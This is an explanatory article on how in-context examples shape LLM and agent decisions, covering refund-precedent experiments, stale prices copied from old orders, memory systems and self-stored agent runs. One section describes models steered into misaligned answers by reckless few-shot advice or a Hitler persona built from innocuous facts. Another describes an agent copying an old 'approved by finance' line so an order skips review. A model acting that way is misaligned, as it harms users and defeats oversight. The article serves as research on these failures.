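Suppose a prompt contains several old refund requests, each followed by a short explanation and a decision. A model can pick up the answer format from them, such as one sentence of reasoning and then APPROVE or DENY. It can also pick up a procedure, such as counting the days since purchase first, or a mapping from cases to answers, such as approving late requests if the product was faulty. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from the prompt without changing its weights. The format and procedure can be useful even if the old decisions were wrong, but a wrong mapping conflicts with the refund policy.

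The best-known mechanism for copying a pattern is the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads let a language model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If token B came right after token A earlier in the context, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The later head finds a token whose record matches the current token, and copies that token as the prediction.

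For instance, if the context contains "Decision: APPROVE", the record attached to APPROVE shows that "Decision:" came before it. When "Decision:" appears again, the later head finds APPROVE and makes it more likely to come next. This works for any pair of tokens, and it happens whether or not the earlier approval was correct.

Researchers disagree about how much of few-shot learning this copying explains. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small models but mainly correlational evidence for large ones. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that few-shot performance dropped in larger models when the researchers blocked the copying pattern. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled induction heads and function-vector heads, which encode the task the examples share,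 in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Once they had separated out the heads that do both jobs, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still caused a large drop. Copying is therefore probably only part of the explanation. A model also works out what task the examples belong to, and wrong examples could distort that too.

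### Do the answers in the examples matter?

An example's label is the answer attached to it. In 2022, it seemed that wrong labels might do little harm. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-3, examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. In nearly every model, performance fell by no more than five points. It fell further when the labels were random English words or the example texts came from an unrelated source. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format.

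A year later, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. One large OpenAI model's accuracy, scored against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the reversal perfectly would have lowered it to 9.7% (100% − 90.3%), so the model followed the reversal most of the time. Small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meanings.

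The two findings are compatible. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model falls back on what it already knows, whereas reversed labels follow a consistent rule. The models also differed. Wei and colleagues count all the GPT-3 models they tested as small because none fell clearly below chance when labels were reversed. Training a model to follow instructions made it less likely to adopt reversed labels.

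Reversed labels can still make small models less accurate. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that Llama-3.1-8B classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight reversed ones, which is about chance. The model did not consistently apply either the reversed rule or the correct one.

Correctly labelled examples can still bias a model through the number of examples with each label and their order. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-3 favoured the most common label in the prompt and the one that came last. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, when only half were. Reordering the examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

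To correct for this, the researchers replaced the new review with the meaningless text "N/A". After one set of examples, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive, so they moved the dividing line between the two labels from 50% to 61.8% for that prompt. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Newer models also respond to a run of one-sided answers, though where the run appears seems to matter less. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), 12 models gave yes-or-no verdicts in code review, content moderation and nutrition after a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five points on average. Five turns had the same effect as 50, and the effect of five one-sided turns did not depend on where they appeared in a 50-turn history.

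### Three past refunds

These classification tests had no written policy that could override the examples. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested decisions that had one. Each prompt contained a policy, a new request and three past cases, with an instruction to decide by applying the policy to the facts of the request.

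The main tests used paraphrases of nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. One researcher wrote 310 requests, and the team kept the 65 that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which approved each of them in one, two or three of four tries. Each past case was a near-copy of the new request with one to five details changed.

In one request, a customer asks Steam to refund a survival game because an update removed the online co-op mode that the store page had advertised. The customer bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. Steam's policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play. Steam reviews requests outside those limits and may refuse them, so granting or refusing this one is defensible.

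The three past customers made the same complaint, but each case had a feature that called for denial. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had a ban from Valve's anti-cheat system, which forfeits the refund. The last had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. DeepSeek decided the new request six times in each of four conditions:

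| Past cases in the prompt | New request approved |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 |
| Three, recorded as DENY | 0 of 6 |
| The same three, with no recorded decision | 0 of 6 |
| The same three, recorded as APPROVE | 6 of 6 |

In one answer, with the APPROVE records in its prompt, DeepSeek cited "similar past cases" and called the missing co-op mode valid grounds for a refund. Two of those records contradicted the prompt's rules on in-game currency and bans. The model still used the records as guidance on how to exercise discretion, though it could have taken the contradictions as a sign that the records were unreliable.

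Switching the labels on three records from DENY to APPROVE had a large average effect in all three models. Yao and colleagues define this label effect as the approval rate with three APPROVE records minus the rate with three DENY records, averaged over past cases whose facts support approval and those whose facts support denial. They also measured it on policies of invented organisations, which no model could have seen in training.

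| Model | Label effect, invented policies | Label effect, public policies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +53.7 points | +41.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +31.2 points | +32.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +30.9 points | not tested |

The role of the message containing the past cases made no clear difference. On the invented policies, DeepSeek's label effect was between 41 and 46 points whether the cases arrived in a user message, an assistant message or a tool result. Reasoning before the answer reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. But it also lowered the approval rate with no past cases from 54% to 25%, which may account for part of the reduction.

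### The facts work against the decisions

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates for the 65 requests under the public policies.

| Recorded decisions | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The label effect is the difference between the top and bottom rows, which is 38.5 points in one column and 44.9 in the other, averaging 41.7. The middle row isolates the effect of the facts. Past cases that deserved approval made DeepSeek approve the new request about 26 points less often than past cases that deserved denial did. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 21 points.

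A developer who added correctly approved past cases to make an agent more generous could therefore make it stricter. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of new requests when shown three past cases that deserved approval and had received it, compared with 55.1% when shown none.

The model may be comparing the new request with the past cases. In the Steam example, the past cases that deserved approval all involved less than two hours of play, so a request with three hours looks weak beside them. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues compared each set with a search that returned no cases. Past cases that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 22.3 points, and those that deserved denial raised it by 6.7 points, though that increase could be chance.

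Such a comparison might be a correction, if the past cases helped the model notice a real defect in the request. In that case, approval should fall mainly on requests that deserve denial. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone and then agreed on an answer for each. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on the 19 requests that they would have approved and by 23.3 points on the 20 that they would have denied. (For the remaining request, they found the information insufficient.)

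This is why the researchers doubt that the effect is simply a correction. It moved the model away from people's answer on the requests they would have approved. But with so few requests, the true difference between the two groups could be more than 20 points in either direction.

Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the result. The model may notice that the new request lacks something the approvable cases have, whether or not the policy makes that feature decisive. Or strong cases may raise the model's standard in general, as an excellent essay can make the next one seem worse. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need approvable past cases that don't reveal anything missing from the new request, but they had too few.

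### Near-copies and close calls

The label effect was much weaker when the past cases resembled a different request. In another run with DeepSeek, each of the 65 requests appeared either with its own near-copies or with near-copies of another request under the same policy. The label effect was 42.7 points with the request's own near-copies and 9.0 points with the other request's, and the 9.0 is not clearly different from zero. The effect of the facts shrank much less, from 29.0 to 22.3 points.

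The word APPROVE appeared three times in both sets, so the two label effects should have been about equal if DeepSeek had merely copied it. The model apparently gave a past decision more weight when the case resembled the new one. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a looser form of induction head could work this way, by matching similar passages as well as identical ones. The two sets also differed in their facts and in the rules they involved, so similarity may not explain the entire gap. Still, a search for similar cases is likely to find the most influential ones. Yao and colleagues wrote or generated all their near-copies, so how often such a search would find near-copies in a real archive is unknown.

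The 65 requests were also chosen because they were close calls for DeepSeek. On 72 other requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, the label effect was 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 for the close calls in the same test. Both figures are small partly because the past cases in this test resembled a different request from the one being decided. The effect was practically zero on the 44 requests that DeepSeek always denied when shown no past cases.

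The results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that firm decisions can change too. On 45 of the 65 requests, Luna gave the same answer in all six tries without past cases. With near-copies in the prompt, the label effect on those 45 requests was still 27.2 points. A developer who tests an agent without past cases could therefore conclude that a decision is stable when three records would change it.

Requests with a calculable answer gave no clear result. DeepSeek decided 24 requests that needed one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. It was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correctly recorded ones and 81.2% when the records were reversed. Correct past cases seem to have helped, and reversed ones may have removed that benefit without making the model less accurate than it was with none. With only 24 requests, though, these differences could be due to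 chance.

### Deciding the old cases again

A single wrong record can affect every later request that resembles it. To test a safeguard against this, Yao and colleagues built a store of 468 past cases under the invented policies, reversed some of the recorded decisions, and used keyword search to choose three cases for each request. Before the harness showed a case, a model decided it again using only the policy and the facts, and the new decision replaced the stored one.

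The safeguard missed the goal the researchers had set in advance. The goal was to cut a measure of the shift that resulted from reversing a quarter of the records at random by at least 70%. Four versions, which differed in the checking model and in how many cases were checked separately, cut the measure by an estimated 31% to 50%, and none of these reductions was statistically clear. The measure also included shifts caused by the checking model's own mistakes.

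The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis that counted only movement toward the reversed records. The table shows this movement in percentage points. In the last column, the reversed records were those the search ranked highest.

| What DeepSeek saw | 25% reversed at random | 25% reversed, top-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work each one out again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
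| Stored decisions, majority of four answers | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Facts only | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Decisions made again by a model | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

The model in the last row sees no past cases, so reversed records can't influence it, and any change in its result has other causes. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the difference between stored decisions and new ones is large. Taking the majority of four answers didn't help, because all four were based on the same wrong records. Telling the model to rework the old decisions had almost no effect when the errors were among the top-ranked cases.

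Deciding the old cases again can introduce new errors. When all the stored records were correct, DeepSeek's decisions with the safeguard differed from its usual ones in 22% to 30% of cases, compared with 15% when it repeated the task without the safeguard. Only one of the four versions was clearly worse than repetition. The test also favoured DeepSeek as the checker, since the researchers had used its decisions to confirm 288 of the 468 records.

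Leaving out past cases altogether can also reduce accuracy. On 44 requests that a single rule settles, DeepSeek was right 89.4% of the time without past cases and 94.7% with them, even though a quarter of those cases recorded a wrong decision. With the safeguard, its accuracy was between 94.7% and 97.0%.

### When bad examples change unrelated answers

Examples can also affect answers on subjects they don't cover. In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. Researchers first observed this in models fine-tuned on bad examples. Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that examples in the context can also cause it, without any fine-tuning.

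Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether reading bad advice is enough to cause this. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. The advice appeared either as earlier answers by an assistant, which is the usual few-shot format, or as documents to consult. A second model scored each response for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted coherent responses scoring below 30 as misaligned.

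Gemini gave misaligned responses less than 1% of the time after the documents. With the same advice as few-shot examples, the rate was 30.0 points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. The gap appeared with all ten sets of examples that the researchers tried for each subject. It also remained when they kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, medicine and crime:

| Advice in the context | As few-shot examples | As documents |
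|---|---|---|
| Finance | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

A blind check by people found slightly more misaligned responses to the few-shot examples than the scoring model had.

Gemini gave no misaligned responses when the same question-and-answer pairs were labelled as negative examples or as other people's cases, so the layout was not the cause. When the researchers asked it to continue in the style of the documents, the rate of misaligned responses rose from 0% to 68.0%. The harmful content had its effect when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. A retrieved file of old answers that is harmless as reference material could therefore cause harm once a harness formats it as examples.

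Other models reacted less or not at all. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points for finance. It also largely resisted a request to continue advice that arrived in a tool result, while Gemini followed the request. Liu and colleagues also tested models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.5, and found no gap in several of them.

Examples can steer a model even when each one is harmless. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, 2026) put true, innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler's life into the context as questions and answers, such as where he was born and what music he liked, without naming him. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B quickly became more likely to answer as Hitler. On 38 questions about ethics, daily life and other subjects, its average alignment score fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. GPT-4.1 also took on the persona,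 but its alignment fell less.

The researchers explain the sudden change with Bayes' rule. Suppose, for illustration, the odds that the conversation calls for Hitler's voice start at 1 to 1,000, and each fact triples them. Three facts bring the probability to about 3%, six to 42% and nine to 95%. The first few examples would seem harmless in a test, but a few more of the same kind would change the model's behaviour.

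The researchers told a reader who had tried to repeat the experiment that the effect is largely role-play. The reader's model had often produced comments that someone seemed to be building a profile of a person. Questions and answers about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced practically no change, even with 90 examples, perhaps because they don't suggest a character from the model's training data.

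## How do old prices, approvals and states get into new decisions?

In the refund experiments, old cases pushed a model towards a decision, but old cases can also supply the facts for one. A past purchase order contains a price, a stock level and perhaps an approval. An agent preparing a similar order may copy these details as if somebody had just checked them, which is example laundering.

### What an agent can reuse

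The layout of an old order stays useful for years, and so does its procedure as long as the company's policy stays the same. An agent can learn from an old order to multiply the price by the quantity, compare the total with a limit and ask for approval if the total is higher, but the values in those steps apply only to that order on that day.

| Part of the example | What to do with it in a new order |
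|---|---|
| Layout and wording | Reuse |
| Sequence of steps | Reuse if the policy hasn't changed |
| Price | Look up the supplier's current price |
| Approval limit | Read it in the current policy |
| Approval | Get one for this order |
| Stock level | Query the inventory |
| State of an account or budget | Query the account |
| Dates and deadlines | Work them out from today's date |

### A toner order

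Take an invented company where any order above $2,500 needs approval from finance. The agent that buys office supplies has one worked example in its prompt, from March:

- 50 toner cartridges at $40 each
- Total: $2,000
- Approval limit: $2,500
- Approval required: no

Months later, an employee asks for another 50 cartridges. The price is now $58, so the total is 50 × $58 = $2,900, and the agent must ask finance for approval. If it copies the old price of $40, it gets $2,000 again and concludes that it needs no approval. The total is then $900 too low, and the request never reaches finance, where somebody might have noticed the old price.

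A reviewer who checked only the agent's reasoning would find nothing wrong, because the agent multiplied and applied the limit correctly. An order for 50 cartridges reaches the limit at $50 each, so if the current price were $45, the agent would still be right that it needs no approval. A developer who tested only small price changes could therefore miss the more serious error, which is wrongly deciding that an order needs no approval.

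In a variant of the case, the March record also contains the line "approved by finance". The agent looks up the current price, calculates $2,900 and sees that the order needs approval. It then copies the line from the March record into the new order. The price and the total are correct, but finance has never seen the order. The line was true of the $2,000 purchase in March. Looking up the price again would not expose the mistake, and the agent would have to find an approval that names this order and covers this amount.

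### Values copied from old runs

No published experiment found so far isolates copied prices or approvals in current agents, so how often an agent would copy the $40 has to be inferred from related tests.

The closest of these is by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro first completed 623 tasks on simulated websites, in workplace software and in everyday apps. The researchers then built 2,391 further tasks from these. Some repeated the original request, while the others kept the procedure but changed values such as the user, file, date or record. For each new task, a search selected one old run, and the agent received it in one of three forms:

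- the full record, with every action, tool input and result
- a general summary, written in advance without knowledge of the new task
- a note written for the new task, which gave the procedure, the values to look up again, the conditions for using the procedure and a final check

The agent completed 38.4% of the tasks without any history, 47.9% with the summary, 51.6% with the full record and 62.3% with the note. The advantage of the full record almost disappeared as more values changed. The table shows how many percentage points each form of history added to the success rate, depending on how much the new task differed from the old one.

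| Form of history | No change | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | +26.9 | +19.3 | +9.7 | +2.2 |
| General summary | +18.2 | +15.6 | +10.2 | +5.3 |
| Note | +29.6 | +28.6 | +24.5 | +20.1 |

A large change meant at least four new values, or both a new subject and a new starting state for the task. On these tasks, an agent with the full record repeated an outdated value 46.9% of the time, although its prompt described the history as advisory. With the note, it did so 10.9% of the time. The agent found the current values before using them on 31.7% of tasks with the full record and on 77.8% with the note. People judged this by reading the old record, the new task and the agent's actions, so the figures aren't based on task failure alone.

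Almost half is a high rate, but it can't be applied directly to the toner order. It includes outdated values in actions, outputs and tool inputs, so the rate of wrong tool calls could be lower. Li and colleagues give the figure only for large changes, while a repeat order may differ from the old one in a single price. They also tested only one model. On the other hand, they did not measure irreversible side effects or policy violations, so an agent that placed a wrong order would have scored no worse than one that gave up.

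The note was also much shorter than the full record, but length can't fully explain its advantage, because the general summary was equally short and did little better than the record after large changes. The note may have done better because it left out the old values, but it was also tailored to the new task, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Developers of agents that operate a computer screen have a similar reason to remove details. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a demonstration starts as a recording of every mouse and keyboard action. The harness turns the recording into a list of subtasks with goals and leaves out the screen coordinates, so the agent has to find each button on the live screen. The equivalent in the toner example would be to replace the $40 with a blank and an instruction to look up the price.

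### Copying against following a rule

Researchers studying simpler tasks call part of this problem "copy bias". *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) describes it as a model copying words from its examples instead of learning the task they demonstrate. The term also appears in the title of *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024).

Copying and learning lead to the same answer in most tests, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed one where the answers differ. Each prompt defined four endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then showed several combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and ended with a request for "big many wug". The answer that follows from the definitions is "wug-or-nak", while a model that copies the ending of the nearest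 example gives "wug-or-um".

Six of 17 open models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size alone did not determine the preference, since Pythia-12B, from an older model family, copied the answer while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. An agent's tendency to reuse an old price may also vary widely by model, although these prompts contained no prices and the models had no tools.

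Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to stop attending to the copied ending. This changed how strongly the model favored one answer over the other, but it still never wrote the correct form by itself. Similarly, an agent that has learned to distrust the $40 price still doesn't know that the price is $58.

Old values can also reach an agent without the model copying them. *TRAP* (2026) examines tool results from one task that arrive unchanged in a later one, such as through a message queue or a saved session that the harness restores. The $40 would then look like the result of a lookup for the current order. An agent that followed the right procedure would still use the wrong price, unless the harness recorded when the result was produced and for which task. The researchers built these routes themselves and do not claim that particular agent products are vulnerable.

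### When old and new values sit side by side

A fresh lookup adds $58 to the context but does not remove the $40. The agent then has to choose between them. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, use "stale binding" for the error of answering with an old value of the right variable. (A binding is the link between a variable, such as the toner price, and its value.)

In their basic test, a prompt assigned a series of values to one variable, with unrelated lines in between, and the model had to give the latest. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had only one value. Its accuracy fell as old values accumulated and as the prompt grew longer:

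| Old values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Across these tests and others with four old values, the model gave 333 wrong answers. All of them were values from the prompt, and 331 were old values of the right variable. With eight old values, 44% of the outdated answers were the most recent old value, compared with the 12.5% expected if the model had picked at random. Such errors are hard to spot because the price was correct until recently.

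More capable models handled far longer series of changes. In a related test, an item's identifier changed 256 times, and a later message called one of the old identifiers obsolete. GPT-4o gave an old identifier in 32 of 36 cases even when the researchers asked for a sentence of reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34. A few plainly stated price changes should therefore cause little trouble for current reasoning models.

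A model that answers with an old value may still have the current one represented internally. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B during conversations about a user's changing preferences. When the model answered with an old preference, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%.

A simplified model with a single layer shows how this can happen. Assume that the model copies a value with a probability equal to its share of attention. Let s_c be the attention score of the current value, s₁ to s_k the scores of k old values, and T a constant that controls how much differences in score matter. Then the odds of copying the current value rather than any old one are

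e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(s_k/T)).

Suppose the current price gets four times the weight of any single old price. The model then copies the current price 80% of the time when there is one old price, 50% when there are four, and 33% when there are eight, even though the current price's score never changes. Real models have many layers, and the measurements only partly fit this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points larger in failures than in correct answers, but Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear difference.

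A label such as "March order, price no longer current" may not stop an agent from using the old price. The researchers tested a similar label by adding an explicit statement that an old preference no longer applied. Qwen2.5-7B still answered with the old preference 14.8% of the time when the statement came early in the conversation, and 36.7% of the time when it came shortly before the question. GPT-4o never gave the old preference either way. A harness that retrieves an old order and pastes it just above the new request creates a similar arrangement and could mislead an agent running on a small, cheap model.

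Restating the current value just before the question raised accuracy from 37.6% to 88.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 41.7% to 65.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. Shifting attention towards the current value worked better in the Llama model, raising accuracy to 88.6%. But both methods relied on a program to identify the current value, and a program that can do this could put the price straight into the order.

### Frontier models and long logs

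The most advanced models often failed when they had to work out a current state from a long series of changes. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels between 16 slots in a warehouse, or files between slots in a software release, and asked what one slot now contained. Some operations had no effect because they had been cancelled or belonged to a test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed each slot's final contents.

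These models had no tools, so they had to trace in text a very long calculation that an ordinary program could do at once. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but this is weak evidence of stale binding. With 16 items and so many moves, most items had probably passed through every slot, so almost any wrong answer would name a former occupant.

In a variation on these logs, an operation marked "pending" took effect only if a later line confirmed it, much like a request awaiting approval. Opus was right in 12 of 17 such logs, compared with 16 of 17 when each line stated its own effect. The difference could be chance, but this case seems worth testing further because an agent might easily read a request for approval and miss the refusal.

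The results were much better on tasks closer to the toner order. In 24 scenarios, models had to book venues, catering and transport, or schedule sessions, while requirements changed and some instructions were withdrawn. The scheduling logs also contained unchanged copies of old plans that had succeeded under earlier requirements. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each made the best possible choice in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts with the full history. No readable response contained a wrong decision, and the remaining responses were cut off, badly formatted or otherwise unusable.

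This is good evidence that strong models don't routinely plan with outdated facts when the context contains every change and explains which instruction takes precedence. But the toner agent has no message about the price increase in its context.

### When nobody announces the change

People often mention a change without saying which earlier facts it affects. For example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they have broken a leg. They never say they have stopped cycling, but the assistant shouldn't suggest a bicycle route for the coming week. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

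In half the tests, old and new statements concerned the same fact. For example, a user who lived in Seattle later talked about setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half the link was indirect, as with the broken leg and the commute. Each scenario came with three requests:

- **A direct question:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **A request that assumes the old state:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
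- **A neutral request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

In the table, the number before each slash is for changes to the same fact, and the number after it is for indirect changes. The memory systems LightMem and CUPMem both ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct question | Assumes the old state | Neutral request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
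| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the changes to a single fact when asked about them, but when a request contained an outdated assumption, it rejected the assumption only 30% of the time. Models released since this May 2026 test may do better. The gap still matters for agents, because people who want something done rarely ask whether their facts are current.

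Even when LightMem had retrieved the new information, it failed on 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the requests that assumed the old state. It retrieved the new information equally often for both, in 77.5% of cases. A request that mentions daily cycling resembles the old memory more than it resembles a note about a broken leg, but LightMem ranked the old memory first for 84.5% of the requests with an outdated assumption, compared with 88.2% of the direct questions. The wording of the request must therefore account for most of the difference in failures, since it presents the old fact as settled and gives the model a different task.

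The same could happen if an employee wrote, "Toner is still under the limit, so please place the usual order." The request contains a false assumption, the March example seems to confirm it, and the employee has asked for an order, not a price check. This is an inference, because Chao and colleagues tested conversations with personal assistants, not purchasing.

Some of the failures are debatable. A user who says after the injury that they cycle every day might have recovered, and an assistant should normally believe the latest statement. In one of the indirect cases, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives there, but the user could have been travelling. Experts reviewed every scenario, and the grading model's judgments matched people's 95.8% of the time, but that agreement doesn't show that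 every expected conclusion was the only reasonable one.

LightMem also missed chances to correct its records earlier. When new information came in, the related old memory was among the three closest entries 60.5% of the time. LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, so the old and new versions both stayed in storage.

When CUPMem, the researchers' own system, stores new information, a model looks for older memories that the information might affect, including ones on other subjects. It then keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% overall with CUPMem and 8.7% when it read the conversation history, shortened to fit its context window. CUPMem was still weak on neutral requests, where it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system, so recording that a fact is outdated evidently doesn't ensure that the agent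 accounts for the change when it plans.

A system like this also reacts only when it receives news, and a supplier can raise a price without the agent being told. *ERRAND* (2026) deals with stored facts that change in this way and the effort of checking them. It describes two runs in which the fuse required for an item changed from short to long at step 641. In one run, the agent relied on its stored record and failed the order. In the other, the agent's memory marked the record as doubtful and included a deadline for checking it, and an errand to the same place brought back the new value before the order arrived. The researchers looked for a pair of runs with this contrast, so the case illustrates how an outdated record can spoil an order but doesn't estimate how often that happens.

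## What happens when an agent learns from its own past runs?

A developer chose the March toner order as an example, but many agents collect their own examples. When such an agent finishes a task, its harness stores the run and later shows it to the model as a few-shot example for a similar task. A mistake in one run can then spread to many later ones. Mistakes can spread this way without an attacker, though an attacker can also plant runs in the store.

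### How one decision becomes several precedents

Let D be the store of past runs, each a pair (q, e) of a task q and what the agent did, e. For a new task:

1. The harness searches D for the K runs whose tasks most resemble the new one.
2. The model receives these runs as examples and works through the new task.
3. The harness adds the new run to D, either always or only if it passes some check.

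Suppose a refund agent that retrieves up to three similar past runs (K = 3) wrongly approves a late request because the customer called the product faulty. Nobody complains, so the harness stores the run. For the next late request of this kind, the agent retrieves that run and approves again. It retrieves two of these approvals for the third request and three for the fourth.

By then the store holds three approvals that look like separate decisions because their customers, dates and explanations differ. The agent decided the question without a precedent only once, so by the Bayesian standard the three approvals are little more evidence than one. A program that looks for repeated text wouldn't recognise them as copies. The refund experiments showed that three recorded approvals can be enough to change a new decision.

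### Following stored runs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this loop with three agents:

- **EHRAgent** writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It answered 2,392 questions, with four past runs as examples each time.
- **AgentDriver** plans a car's path for the next few seconds. It had 2,000 test cases and saw one past run for each.
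- **CIC-IoT Agent** identifies the type of attack in network traffic from connected devices. It had 1,200 cases and saw three past runs for each.

Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer models now outperform. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same trends on the driving task.

In all three agents, the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the new output resembled the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience-following". For EHRAgent, they measured how similar the questions were in meaning and used a plagiarism detector to measure how similar the code was. The correlation alone is weak evidence of imitation, because similar tasks often have similar right answers.

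In a second, more convincing test, the researchers gave AgentDriver the same retrieved examples but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. Performance was better from the start, so the errors in the stored paths must have been harming new plans, an effect called error propagation. It resembles self-conditioning, except that the errors come from earlier sessions. When the harness stored every run, the performance gap between the two versions kept growing.

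### What to store and what to delete

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding runs, all starting from the same 100 to 180 records. The table shows each agent's success rate.

| What the harness stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
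| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new for the first two agents and made almost no difference to the third. Even a crude check could help. EHRAgent's success rate was more than twice as high with the model's check as with no check, although that check was only the model's own signal that it had finished. The check in the last row represents a careful human reviewer, but it used the benchmark's correct answers, which a working agent rarely has.

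The researchers also tested two rules for deleting runs. The first deletes runs that the search has rarely retrieved during a recent period. The second deletes a run that has served as an example at least five times if the average score of the resulting work is too low.

With the strict check, the second rule raised EHRAgent's success rate from 38.9% to 42.7%, AgentDriver's from 50.9% to 51.8%, and CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model did the scoring, the same rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%, because a model that scores poorly can cause good examples to be deleted. With both rules and the strict check, EHRAgent had 248 records instead of 1,012 and succeeded 42.9% of the time.

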